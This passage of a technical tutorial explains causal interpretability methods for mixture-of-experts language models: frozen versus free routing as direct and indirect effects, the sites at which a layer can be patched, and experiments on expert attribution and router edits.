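&+ \underbrace{Y(v_1, r_1) - Y(v_1, r_0) - Y(v_0, r_1) + Y(v_0, r_0)}_{4}.
\end{aligned}$$

A researcher who already has the base, free and frozen results needs only one more run to fill in the table.

Epidemiologists faced this problem long before anyone patched a network. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, ask when an exposure's direct effects can be separated from those that pass through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, gives general formulas for both. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may also affect recovery. The drug corresponds to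 the patch, the aspirin to the route, and recovery to the output.

A controlled direct effect compares treated with untreated patients who all take the same prescribed dose of aspirin. In the layer, we change $a$ while one chosen expert runs both times, which gives an effect of 2 for A and 6 for B. A natural direct effect keeps each patient's aspirin at whatever they would take without the drug. In the layer, this is the frozen-route effect, which is 2. For the natural indirect effect, Pearl withholds the drug but gives each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. In the layer, $a$ stays at 1 while B runs, which gives an effect of −2.

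The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not in general. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. In the layer, the reverse change takes $a$ from 3 back to 1 while B keeps running, which has an effect of 1 − 7 = −6. The natural indirect effect is −2, so the total is −2 − (−6) = 4. In a linear system, reversing the change only flips the sign of the direct effect, so subtracting the reverse effect is the same as adding the original one.

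"Natural indirect effect" has two definitions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) define it with the treatment in place, as $Y(v_1, r_1) - Y(v_1, r_0)$, which is 7 − 5 = 2. Robins and Greenland called this quantity the total indirect effect. It includes the interaction, so adding it to the frozen-route effect gives 4. Rerouting therefore lowers the output by 2 under Pearl's definition but raises it by 2 under this one. Geiger and colleagues include the interaction in both parts, so their formulas give a direct effect of 6 and an indirect effect of 2, which add to 8. A paper that reports the indirect effect of routing needs to state the formula it uses.

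The frozen-route effect is half of the total here, but the other half can't be attributed to routing, because the routing term alone is negative. Xu and colleagues give the same caution about their ratio of fixed-route to free-route effects, which was above 90% on both of their models.

### Runs that a clinical trial cannot perform

The frozen-route output of 5 combines the patched value with the route from a run without the patch. Statisticians call this kind of combination a cross-world quantity, because in a medical study no single patient's history would contain both parts. Pearl, crediting Robins and Greenland, explains that measuring it would require testing the same people twice. To find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment, researchers would have to treat that patient, who would then no longer belong in the untreated group.

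According to Robins and Greenland, even a randomized crossover trial, in which each participant receives both conditions at different times, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Randomizing both the exposure and the intermediate variable still does not separate the effects if the two variables interact, as the value and the route do in our layer. Naimi and colleagues (2014) review the long dispute over how to interpret natural effects, much of which concerns the cross-world independence assumptions these effects require.

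A network has no such trouble, because we can reset it:

1. Run the base input and record which experts each router selects for each token.
2. Run the source input and record the activation.
3. Run the base input again, insert the source activation, and make every later router use its recorded selection.

Nothing carries over between runs, so if the weights, the input and any random numbers stay the same, the last run differs from the first only where the researcher changed it. Nguyen replays routes this way, storing the indices of the selected experts and substituting them in later passes. To get the output for $a = 1$ with expert B, we record the route from the patched run in which the route was free to change, then replay it without the patch. Such experiments are instances of Geiger and colleagues' recursive interchange intervention, in which a variable takes the value it would have under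 another interchange intervention.

All four outputs in the table are then direct measurements, and they can be averaged over inputs without assuming independence. The software can still have bugs, so Du and colleagues also patch each run with its own recorded values and check that the output doesn't change. But a cross-world run may not be informative about how the network normally works, even though it can be performed.

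### Arguments for and against each route

The free route follows the network's own rules everywhere except at the patch. It is the right choice for predicting the effect of editing an activation in a model that is in use, because the routers in that model will respond. But it combines the effect of the new activation value with the effect of the route change, and the two may cancel. Suppose the base run has $a = 1$ and $b = 2.5$, and we patch in $a = 2$. The router switches from A to B, and the output is 3.5 both before and after. A researcher who looks only at the free-route effect would conclude that $a$ doesn't matter on this input, although the frozen-route effect is 1 and switching experts alone would lower the output by 3.

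Freezing the route removes this confusion. It also makes the result easier to compare with patching in a dense network, since the same operations run before and after the patch. Pearl describes a natural direct effect as switching off a causal path, and freezing the route switches off the path through the router. The experts receive the patched value of $a$, while the routing is still based on the original value.

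But freezing the route can make the model perform a computation that it would never otherwise perform. Expert A normally receives only inputs whose sum is below 4. We could rewrite A so that it returns 100 whenever the sum is 4 or more, and the layer would still give the same output on every input. The free-route result would stay at 7, while the frozen-route result would change from 5 to 100. So the frozen-route effect can depend on a part of the network that doesn't affect the network's behavior.

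This problem is probably worse the further the patch shifts the router's scores. If the forced expert's score falls just short of selection, the expert has likely seen similar inputs in training, and its output should be reasonable. If its score falls far below those of the selected experts, the result is less trustworthy. Researchers could report this gap in router scores alongside a frozen-route effect.

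Freezing the route can also hide a real use of the patched value. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works for this patient only with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero. Similarly, if expert A ignored $a$ and returned $b$, the frozen-route effect in our example would be zero, even though the patched value determines both that B runs and what B returns.

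Transplanting a route is useful for testing hypotheses about the route itself. For example, imposing certain experts on another question is a natural test of the claim that a model marks a type of question by sending it to those experts. However, the network might not choose the imposed route for the base input, with or without the patch. Transplanting also changes the operations and the value at once, so its effect generally matches neither a direct nor an indirect effect. The effect equals the free-route effect when $r_s = r_1$ and the frozen-route effect when $r_s = r_0$.

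Du and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They gave nine mixture-of-experts models a step from a mathematical solution to judge as correct or incorrect, and replaced the router logits with those from another solution. The model then selected and weighted experts by the imported logits, while the experts still processed the base run's activations. Replacing the logits at every routed layer shifted the judgment in all nine models, and by more than random changes of the same size did. But whether the imported logits came from a correct or an incorrect step made a clear difference in only one model. This is evidence against inferring what a route means from the size of its effect, because a transplanted route can disturb a judgment without carrying information about whether the step is correct.

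### How much of the route to freeze

A "frozen" route can describe several interventions, because a router both selects the experts and sets their weights. Nguyen and Xu and colleagues freeze only the choice of experts and let the gate weights respond to the patch.

Suppose our layer multiplies the selected expert's output by the probability the router assigns to that expert. Before the patch, A has probability 0.6 and outputs 3, so the layer outputs 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. After the patch, A has probability 0.3 and B has 0.7.

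| What we freeze | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 | +3.1 |
| Expert identity | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Expert identity and gate weight | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | +1.2 |

Freezing only the experts' identities prevents sudden switches between experts but lets their weights adjust smoothly, much as attention weights do in a dense transformer. However, the router still affects the result. In the table, the drop in the weight it gives A turns a positive effect into a negative one. Freezing the weights too removes the router's influence entirely, but it also removes a smooth dependence that researchers normally leave in place in dense models. Giving the router its old input freezes both identities and weights. To freeze only the identities, the researcher has to override the selection and let the router compute new weights for the old experts.

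The details depend on the model's weighting rule. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) distinguishes models that rescale the selected experts' weights to sum to one from models that use the router's raw probabilities, as our layer now does. With rescaling, a single selected expert always has weight 1, so the difference between the last two rows of the table disappears. It returns when a layer selects several experts, because their relative weights can change. The paper is about switching experts off, after which a researcher can keep the remaining experts' weights, rescale them, or bring in replacement experts. Keeping the old weights lowers their sum, which shrinks the layer's contribution relative to the residual stream. Combining experts from one run with weights from another could cause a similar change of scale, unrelated to what the experts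 compute.

The researcher must also decide how many layers to freeze. Let the output of our layer, with its original unweighted experts, feed a second routed layer. There, expert C doubles its input and expert D returns it unchanged, and the router picks C when the input is below 4 and D otherwise. The base run uses A and then C, and returns 6. After patching $a = 3$, the possible results are:

| Frozen layers | Experts that run | Output | Effect |
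|---|---|---|---|
| None | B, D | 7 | +1 |
| First only | A, D | 5 | −1 |
| Second only | B, C | 14 | +8 |
| Both | A, C | 10 | +4 |

Freezing only some layers produces what Pearl calls a path-specific effect. The change acts along chosen paths, while every other path carries the values it would have carried without the change. Geiger and colleagues show that path patching in dense networks works the same way. Pearl notes that path-specific effects are much harder to identify from data on people than ordinary direct and indirect effects. In a network, computing them takes only a little more bookkeeping.

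Freezing only the next routed layer isolates that router's effect, but later routers then respond to a state that the network would not have produced. In the second row, for example, D processes an output from A that the first router would have prevented if it had not been frozen. Freezing all later layers gives one fixed set of operations from the patch to the output, but each frozen layer may receive an input further from the one for which its router made the recorded choice.

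An experiment in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) weakens one input to a router, recomputes only that router, and counts how often the top two experts change. It does not pass the new selection on to later layers, so it measures how sensitive the routing choice is to that input but cannot show whether the choice affects the output.

In a transformer, attention also carries the effect of a patch to later tokens, so a complete freeze has to fix the routing for those tokens as well. The question of whether to freeze also arises for other discrete choices, such as the number of steps in a network with a halting rule or the order in which a diffusion model fills positions.

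### Keeping only the pairs whose route did not change

Discarding every pair of inputs for which the patch changed the route seems an easy way to avoid choosing between a free and a frozen route. On the remaining pairs, no expert has to run on a token that its router would not have sent it, and the free-route and frozen-route effects are equal as long as only the expert identities are frozen.

The trouble is that this selects pairs by a consequence of the intervention. Consider four base inputs to the original single layer, all with $a = 1$, and patch each with $a = 3$:

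| $b$ | Before the patch | After the patch | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A returns 1 | A returns 3 | 2 |
| 1 | A returns 2 | B returns 8 | 6 |
| 2 | A returns 3 | B returns 7 | 4 |
| 3 | B returns 0 | B returns 6 | 6 |

The average effect is 4.5. Only $b = 0$ and $b = 3$ keep their route, and their average is 4. The two averages happen to be close, but a smaller patch would keep a different set of inputs. With $a = 2$, the inputs $b = 0$, $b = 1$ and $b = 3$ keep their route, with effects of 1, 1 and 3, for an average of about 1.7. On the two inputs that keep their route under both patches, doubling the change in $a$ doubles the average effect, from 2 to 4. Comparing 1.7 with 4 would wrongly suggest that the effect more than doubles. The same problem affects comparisons between layers, since patches at different layers leave different pairs to average over.

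Choosing pairs whose base and source runs already share a route avoids selecting on a consequence of the patch, but the patch can still change the route. In the example at the start of this section, the base and source runs both used A, yet the patched run used B. One advantage of these pairs is that their frozen and transplanted routes are identical.

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when patients die during a trial. If the outcome is quality of life after one year, it is undefined for anyone who has died. This is called truncation by death, and *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* describes it. Comparing the survivors in the two groups can mislead. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* gives the example of a knee surgery trial in which surgery raises the risk of death. If some patient characteristics influence both survival and knee pain,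 the survivors in the surgery group are not comparable with those in the control group, even though the trial assigned patients at random.

The patch is analogous to a treatment, and expert A running is analogous to survival. In the table above, A runs on three inputs before the patch and returns 2 on average. After the patch, it runs only on $b = 0$ and returns 3. The difference is 1, although raising $a$ from 1 to 3 adds 2 to A's output on every input. The difference understates the effect because the patch removed the inputs with larger $b$ from the group. An experimenter makes this mistake by comparing an expert's average output over the tokens it receives in each condition.

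In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed principal stratification as a remedy. It groups patients by what would happen to them under each treatment, so treatment cannot move anyone between groups. Rubin, in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, applies it to quality of life in trials where some patients die. The relevant group there is the patients who would survive under either treatment. *Hard, harder, hardest* describes a related use for intermediate outcomes in general, which separates patients whose intermediate outcome would be the same under both treatments from those whose outcome would differ.

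Pairs that keep their route correspond to the group with an unchanged intermediate outcome, so their average effect is a valid causal effect, but only for those pairs. It excludes the inputs on which the patch changes the route, and these may be the most interesting ones.

In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient under both treatments, so the members of a stratum are unknown. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* raises this objection and adds that the stratum may be small or even empty, and that estimating the effect within it depends on cross-world assumptions that no experiment can test. We can run a network under both conditions and list the stratum's members exactly, but there may still be very few. If each routing choice had a 99% chance of staying the same under a patch, independently of the others, a model with 48 routed layers would keep its full route in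 about 62% of patches for one token, and in fewer than 1 in 10,000 for twenty tokens.

The analogy also fails because a patient who has died has no quality of life to measure, whereas a network whose route has changed still produces an output. Replaying the old route also makes the missing expert run. Experimenters therefore don't have to discard pairs whose route changes. They can measure the free-route and frozen-route effects on every pair, then report them separately for pairs that kept their route and pairs that didn't, along with the size of each group.

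## Where to patch a mixture-of-experts layer

A researcher who has decided how to treat the route must also decide which value to copy. A mixture-of-experts layer computes several values between its input and its output, and a patch at each one changes a different part of the calculation. Let $x$ be the residual stream after the layer's attention step. With normalization and a shared expert added, and the router's bias left out, the layer formula given earlier becomes

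$$\begin{aligned}
u &= \mathrm{norm}(x), \qquad s = W_r u, \qquad S = \mathrm{TopK}(s, k), \\
m &= \sum_{i \in S} g_i E_i(u), \qquad x' = x + m + E_{\text{shared}}(u).
\end{aligned}$$

The router selects among the routed experts $E_i$ for each token, while a shared expert runs on every token. OLMoE, a small open model, has no shared experts, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two in each mixture-of-experts layer.

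### From the incoming to the outgoing residual stream

To compare the sites, let $x$ be a single number and leave out the normalization. Three routed experts return $x$, $2x$ and $-x$, the router selects two of them, and a shared expert returns $0.5x$.

In the base run $x = 2$, and the exponentials of the three router logits are in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1. The router selects experts 1 and 2 with gate weights 0.75 and 0.25, so the routed sum is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. The layer returns 2 + 2.5 + 1 = 5.5.

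In the source run, $x = 4$ and the router selects experts 2 and 3 with gate weights 0.6 and 0.4. The routed sum is 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 4 = 3.2, and the layer returns 4 + 3.2 + 2 = 9.2.

| Copied into the base run | What the layer recomputes | Shared expert's output | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming residual stream | Everything | 2, recomputed | 9.2 |
| Router logits | Selection, gate weights, routed experts | 1, unchanged | 4.6 |
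| Selection only | Gate weights, routed experts | 1, unchanged | 5.0 |
| Gate weights only | Routed sum | 1, unchanged | 5.4 |
| Output of expert 2 | Routed sum | 1, unchanged | 6.5 |
| Routed sum | Final addition | 1, unchanged | 6.2 |
| Routed sum and shared output | Final addition | 2, copied | 7.2 |
| Outgoing residual stream | Nothing | 2, copied | 9.2 |

Patching the incoming residual stream $x$ gives the same result as patching the outgoing one. After attention, everything the layer does to a token depends only on $x$, so copying all of $x$ reproduces the source run's routing and output for that layer. The results differ if the researcher copies only part of the vector, freezes the layer's route, or patches before attention. They can also differ under expert-choice routing, where tokens compete for places in each expert.

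Patching the router logits at one layer applies the source run's experts and weights to the base run's value. Copying only the selection of experts still uses experts 2 and 3, but weights them by the base run's logits, which gives 2/3 and 1/3.

Gate weights are harder to copy because the two runs may have selected different experts. In the table, expert 2 receives its source weight of 0.6, and expert 1 receives 0 because the source run did not select it. Software often stores the weights as a list sorted from largest to smallest, without recording which expert each belongs to. Copying that list would give 0.6 to expert 1 and 0.4 to expert 2, and the layer would return 5.8 without an error.

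Patching expert outputs raises a similar problem. Expert 2 was active in both runs, so its source output of 8 can replace its base output of 4. Expert 3 was not active in the base run, so it has no base output to replace. The section on causal models covers what happens when a researcher patches such an expert.

The routed sum avoids this difficulty because it is a single vector that exists in every run, whichever experts produced it. As Vicidomini confirmed on two Granite models, a mixture-of-experts layer adds its output to the residual stream exactly as a dense layer does. But patching the sum cannot show which expert mattered. The researcher must also decide whether to include the shared expert in the sum, a choice that accounts for the difference between 6.2 and 7.2 in the table.

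At every site, routers in later layers respond to the patch unless the researcher freezes them.

### Comparing three sites in nine models

RouteVerify (Du et al.) compares patches on the router logits, the routed sum and the outgoing residual stream. If a model has shared experts or a parallel dense branch, patching the routed sum leaves the output of those components as it was in the base run.

Each of the 290 test pairs consists of two solutions to the same problem, with identical text until the first error in one of them. The model reads each solution up to that step and judges the step "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT". Du and colleagues measure the judgment by a margin $M$, the average log probability per token of "INCORRECT" minus that of "CORRECT". Without patching, the nine models judged between 57% and 79% of the steps correctly.

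The researchers patched one fixed layer in each model, and in other runs they patched the logits at every routed layer. They also varied which tokens they patched, from the last token of the step to the whole step. When the base and source steps differed in length, they spread the source positions evenly over the base positions. For a base step of five tokens and a source step of nine, they used source tokens 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

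Their first measure, $T$, uses the two solutions of a pair as sources for each other. Let $\Delta_{E \to C}$ be the change in margin when activations from the erroneous solution replace those in the run on the correct one, and let $\Delta_{C \to E}$ be the change for the reverse patch. Then

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{E \to C} - \Delta_{C \to E}\right).$$

$T$ is positive if activations from a wrong step raise the margin and activations from a correct step lower it. But $T$ can also be positive when the patch carries no information about correctness. Suppose the margin starts at −1 on the correct step and +1 on the wrong one, and a disruptive patch simply makes the model unsure, moving both margins to 0. Then $\Delta_{E \to C} = 1$ and $\Delta_{C \to E} = -1$, so $T = 1$.

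The second measure, $D$, removes this ambiguity by keeping the base run the same. Du and colleagues take a correct step $C'$ and a wrong step $E'$ from a different problem and patch each into the same base run $b$:

$$D = M(b \mid A \leftarrow A(E')) - M(b \mid A \leftarrow A(C')).$$

They average this over the correct and erroneous base runs of each pair. In the disruptive patch example, both terms are 0, so $D = 0$. A positive $D$ means the model's judgment leans further toward "INCORRECT" when the copied activations come from a wrong step.

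Before any patching, a probe (a simple classifier that takes activations as input) was trained on the router logits of each of eight models to test whether the logits contain information about a step's correctness. OLMoE was excluded because it lacked the saved activations. The probes achieved an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88, which is the probability of ranking a random wrong step above a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier given only the words in the step scored about 0.74, which suggests that the probes partly rely on differences in wording. Their success isn't surprising, because the logits are a linear function of the layer's input, and probes on that input scored slightly higher.

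The all-layer logit patches from the previous section, applied over the whole step, gave a positive $T$ in every model. They reversed 6% to 23% of judgments, compared with 3% to 11% for the random changes. Patches using logits from a matched solution to another problem reversed more judgments, 7% to 35%, but also changed the logits more. On average, patching within pairs reduced the margin gap between wrong and correct steps to 33% to 66% of its original size and did not reverse it in any model. Disruption alone could produce this result, so $D$ is needed to interpret it.

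| Patch | Models with a clearly positive $D$ |
|---|---|
| Router logits, one layer, last token | 0 of 9 |
| Routed sum, one layer, last token | 5 of 9 |
| Outgoing residual stream, one layer, last token | 8 of 9 |
| Router logits, all layers, whole step | 1 of 9 |

For all-layer logits, only GPT-OSS-20B gave a positive result, with $D$ at 0.070 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.123). This result needs replication, because if there were no real effect, nine independent tests would still produce at least one such positive result about one time in five. In six other models, the upper end of the interval for $D$ was below 15% of $T$, which is consistent with at most a small dependence on correctness. The estimates for Gemma 4 and OLMoE were too imprecise to rule out a larger dependence.

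In the single-layer runs that measured $T$, the patches changed the set of selected experts in 35% to 93% of cases, depending on the model, so the zero for single-layer logits does not mean that the selection stayed the same.

The residual-stream results show that $D$ can detect dependence on correctness where it exists. However, wrong and correct steps also differ in wording, so Du and colleagues compared source steps with the same label but different wording. They could run this check on seven of the eight models with a positive $D$. Wording did not explain the effect in six of them, but it accounted for about two thirds of it in OLMoE.

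These results do not show that routing is unimportant for judging steps, because a residual-stream patch copies everything that attention and earlier layers have written, whereas a logit patch copies only a choice of experts and their weights. The effect of patching logits also depends heavily on how many layers are patched. Over the whole step, patching the logits at one layer had at most 6% of the residual patch's effect on $T$, while patching them at all layers had between 25% and 134%. A researcher who tested only one layer would therefore have badly underestimated how much routing can change the judgment.

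### Crediting a single expert

If patching the routed sum restores a correct answer, we can then ask which expert was responsible. Lu and colleagues studied this with factual prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", where the correct answer is "Virginia" and the designated wrong answer is "Milan". The source run processes the prompt normally. The base run uses the same prompt but adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here the name of the road. The outcome is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one.

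They first patched the routed sum at the last token, one layer at a time, on 128 facts. The most effective layer was 44 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 19 in Mixtral-8x7B. They then broke the effect down by expert on 128 new facts. An expert's contribution is the drop in the routed sum when that expert is removed and nothing else changes:

$$c_e = m - m_{\setminus e}.$$

An expert's contribution to the routed sum is $g_e E_e(u)$ if the expert is selected and 0 otherwise. Patching one expert meant adding the difference between its contributions in the two runs to the routed sum of the noised run.

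In Qwen3, patching the whole layer raised the outcome by 0.901, and patching expert 69 alone raised it by 0.463, or 51.4% of the whole-layer effect. Expert 69's effect exceeded that of the other selected experts in the layer by 0.400 on average. Scaling the patches to equal size did not remove this advantage. Contributions copied from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.032).

Patching expert 69 had half the effect of patching the whole layer, but that is a modest share of the model's recall. The noise lowered the outcome by about 5.7, and the layer patch recovered 16% of that loss while the expert patch recovered 8%. Patching expert 69 never made the true answer the model's top choice. Its effect exceeded 1.0 for facts about countries, headquarters and places of work but was only 0.02 for genres, so the expert may contribute mainly to recalling geographic facts, although each of these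 figures rests on five to seven facts.

In Mixtral, the expert chosen in the same way restored 0.099, which was 0.175 less than the comparison expert. Lu and colleagues conclude that the right unit to patch is the selected pair, rather than either expert alone. Patching the selected pair did better than patching other pairs by 0.303 on average, but this comparison favors the selected pair by construction. An expert that the source run did not select contributes nothing there, so patching it can only remove its contribution to the noised run or do nothing. When the comparison was limited to experts selected in at least one of the two runs, the advantage fell to 0.176.

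Qwen3 has 128 experts per layer and Mixtral has 8, so the experts in Qwen3 may have narrower roles. This is a guess based on only two models, which also differ in training and in which facts passed the filters.

As noted earlier, contributions defined under fixed routing leave out any rerouting. To see how much this can matter, consider removing expert 1 from the base run of the earlier example, where the routed sum is 2.5:

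- Under fixed routing, expert 2 keeps its weight of 0.25, and the sum falls to 1.
- If the layer rescales the remaining weight to one, the sum rises to 4.
- If the router brings in expert 3 as a replacement, the weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and the sum is 2.

Removing expert 1 changes the sum by −1.5, +1.5 or −0.5. The fixed-routing figure measures how much of the existing sum came from this expert. It can't be used to predict the effect of deleting the expert from the model. It also combines changes in the expert's output with changes in its gate weight, since either can alter $g_e E_e(u)$ between runs.

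### Usage statistics and redundancy

Researchers who want to shrink a mixture-of-experts model often remove the experts that the router uses least. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether four statistics of this kind also show which experts are worth patching: how often the router selects an expert, the average size of its output, its average gate weight when selected, and how much its activations vary.

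The 60 tests covered four statistics at five layers in each of three models: OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Each test used 200 token positions and ranked the experts selected at each position by one statistic. The top-ranked expert was removed and the change in the model's loss recorded, then the same was done with the bottom-ranked expert. If the statistic is a useful guide, removing the top-ranked expert should raise the loss more. The shared experts in Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite stayed in place.

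No statistic passed their criteria in any test. They report effects as Cohen's $d$, here the average difference in damage divided by its standard deviation. The largest was 0.222, for variation in activations at the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE. It passed a t-test after correction for multiple comparisons, but a rank-based test gave a weaker p-value of 0.036, so they classed it as noise.

As a control, experts were ranked by their gate weight at the token being tested. This produced an effect of 0.231 at OLMoE's last layer. The paper treats this effect as real, but its rank-based p-value of 0.019 also misses the corrected threshold, which is 0.01 for the control. The two results are nearly equal in size and similarly fragile, so the contrast between them is weak evidence that the token's own gate weight is a better guide. The data do support the weaker conclusion that none of the four statistics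 is a strong predictor.

Engmann and colleagues explain the failure by redundancy. In OLMoE, they removed up to seven of the eight selected experts at a token, starting with those that had the highest gate weights. At the six layers they tested, the average increase in loss after removing seven was:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in loss (nats) | 0.028 | 0.068 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

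If removing almost any expert in the early and middle layers does little harm, no ranking can separate important experts from unimportant ones there. Even at layer 15, the damage was concentrated in a minority of tokens. The median increase was below 0.02 nats, but the worst 5% of positions had increases of at least 2.6 nats.

"Redundancy" here could mean that the remaining expert supplies what the others would have supplied, or that the whole layer matters little at that token. The second possibility is worth considering because removing one expert moved the residual stream 41 times as far at layer 15 as at layer 0. Removing all eight experts would help distinguish the two, but the experiment was run with at most seven removed.

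Removing experts does matter at layer 15, so redundancy also doesn't explain why the statistics failed there. A better explanation may be that averages over many tokens give little information about any one token. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) identified the 20 features that best predict when the router selects each expert, then grouped them by meaning. Each expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average in GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in OLMoE. An expert that covered a single subject would have one group, while random assignment would give about 16.6. An expert that handles several unrelated subjects can be essential for one token and unnecessary for the next, whatever its average gate weight.

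A null result from patching one expert is weak evidence that the expert does nothing, because other experts may compensate or the expert may matter only for tokens that weren't tested. Patching groups of experts, as Lu and colleagues did in Mixtral, addresses compensation but not the choice of tokens.

### Soft and hard edits of router logits

A researcher can also change router logits without copying them from another run. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do worse in other languages because they fail to use the experts they use in English. They identified experts unusually active on English mathematics or medicine, then promoted those experts while the model answered questions in other languages.

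Their soft edit adds a fraction $\lambda$ of the standard deviation of the token's logits to the logit of expert $k$. Their hard edit raises that logit to the highest value among all experts, plus a tiny random number $\varepsilon$ to avoid exact ties:

$$\text{soft: } s_k' = s_k + \lambda\,\mathrm{sd}(s), \qquad \text{hard: } s_k' = \max_j s_j + \varepsilon.$$

Suppose four experts have logits 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the layer selects two. Experts 1 and 2 run with gate weights 0.73 and 0.27. The standard deviation of the logits is 1.12, so a soft edit with $\lambda = 0.5$ raises expert 3's logit from 1 to 1.56. This is still below expert 2's logit, so the selected experts and their weights stay the same. With $\lambda = 1$, expert 3's logit reaches 2.12, and it displaces expert 2 with a weight of 0.29. A hard edit also displaces expert 2, but gives expert 3 a weight of 0.5.

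After a soft edit, selection still depends partly on the router's original logits, so the edit may have no effect on tokens for which the expert was far from being selected. A hard edit guarantees selection but also gives the expert as much weight as the one the router scored highest. With hard edits alone, an experimenter can't tell whether the expert's presence or its large weight caused the result. Both edits change the logits before the softmax turns them into gate weights, which keeps the weights on their usual scale.

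On mathematics questions in ten languages other than English, the edits raised average accuracy from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE, and from 68.9% to 71.5% in GPT-OSS-20B. The first two models received soft edits and the last received hard ones. Accuracy on medical questions rose by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Suppressing experts never helped, and promoting them in layers just outside the chosen middle ones made performance worse.

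Bandarkar and colleagues read this as evidence that similar routing across languages causes better performance. The gains come only from editing the middle layers, which supports their reading, since a general benefit from disturbing the router would appear in other layers too. But they tuned the edit's strength and the threshold for choosing experts separately for each model, and the gains are small enough for this tuning to matter.

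Their edits also test something different from RouteVerify's patches, which copy a set of logits to test whether one run's routing carries information into another. Promoting an expert tests whether the model would do better if it used that expert more, and this can succeed even if the original routing encodes nothing about the answer.

### Tracing a routing decision to earlier layers

A router logit is itself the result of everything earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, split each logit into portions that belong to earlier components. If $w_n$ is the row of the router's weight matrix for expert $n$, then

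$$s_n = w_n \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot \left(t + \sum_c a_c + \sum_c m_c\right)}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)},$$

where $t$ is the token's embedding, $a_c$ and $m_c$ are the outputs of the attention and mixture-of-experts steps so far, and $\gamma$ is a learned scaling vector. The divisor $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ is the root mean square of the full residual stream. Holding it at its actual value makes the expression a plain sum, so each component has a definite portion of the logit. The same method splits $m_c$ further into individual experts.

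Adding the same amount to every expert's logit doesn't change which experts the router selects, so Li and colleagues measure a component's influence by the variance of its contributions to the logits across experts. In four models, mixture-of-experts outputs usually influenced later routing more than attention outputs did, except in the first few layers. A few experts had unusually strong influence. In OLMoE, expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 affected routing many layers later.

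These portions describe how much each component contributed to a logit in one run. They don't predict what the logit would be without a component, because removing it would also change what the layers in between compute. Li and colleagues tested expert 9 in layer 1 by setting its portion of later logits to zero. This shifted the ranking of the selected experts at layers 5, 10 and 15 far more than doing the same for any other expert in layer 1. But the test subtracts numbers from logits the model has already computed, so it measures only expert 9's direct effect on each router.

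An ablation, which removes an expert and lets the model continue, showed that expert 9 in layer 1 controls whether expert 14 in layer 4 activates, and that the two strongly influence routing from layer 5 onward only when both are active. The decomposition had scored each expert separately.

*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* studies models with an extra state that only routers read, where each layer's addition to the state has an exactly known share in later router logits. Gradient-based scores still predicted the effect of removing an addition and rerunning the rest of the model better than these exact shares did. The cross-layer method is therefore best used to find candidates for patching, since it takes little compute and a component with a large share is a likely place for a patch to cause rerouting.

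### Checking that the patch took effect

Researchers using PyTorch, the software library behind most open models, usually patch with hooks. A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen module finishes running, and it can replace the module's output. If the router sends no token to an expert and the software skips that expert, PyTorch never calls that expert's hook. The patch then does nothing and raises no error, so the researcher records an effect of zero.

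Some implementations call every expert and pass an empty batch to those with no tokens, so a hook on one of those experts runs but has nothing to replace. Others compute all the experts in one combined operation, which leaves no separate module to hook. When an expert runs, it usually receives only its own tokens packed together, so the third row of its output might belong to token 40. A hook that overwrites that row to patch token 3 would then patch the wrong token. It is safer to log which experts and tokens each patch reached.

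Engmann and colleagues required each model to pass four checks:

1. Their loss calculation had to match that of a standard library.
2. The loss had to return to its original value once they removed the hooks.
3. Different token positions had to give different losses.
4. Removing an expert had to do more damage at a position where it was active than at one where it was not.

A stricter version of the last check would remove an expert only at positions where the router did not select it. The loss should then stay the same, apart from numerical error.

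Self-patches, which copy a run's own values back into it, reversed no judgments in any of Du and colleagues' models. This check catches patches written to the wrong place, but not those that the layer never uses. If a hook overwrites the router logits after the layer has selected its experts, both the self-patch and the real patch leave the output unchanged. The researchers therefore also recorded the experts and gate weights that each layer used and confirmed that these followed from the patched logits. In a smaller experiment with three models, all 256 recorded cases per model passed.

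For four of the nine models, the unpatched scores differed slightly between two sets of runs with identical inputs, and Du and colleagues did not find the cause. Accuracy differed by at most 0.006, and each value of $D$ compares patched scores from the same set of runs, so the discrepancy is unlikely to affect their conclusions.

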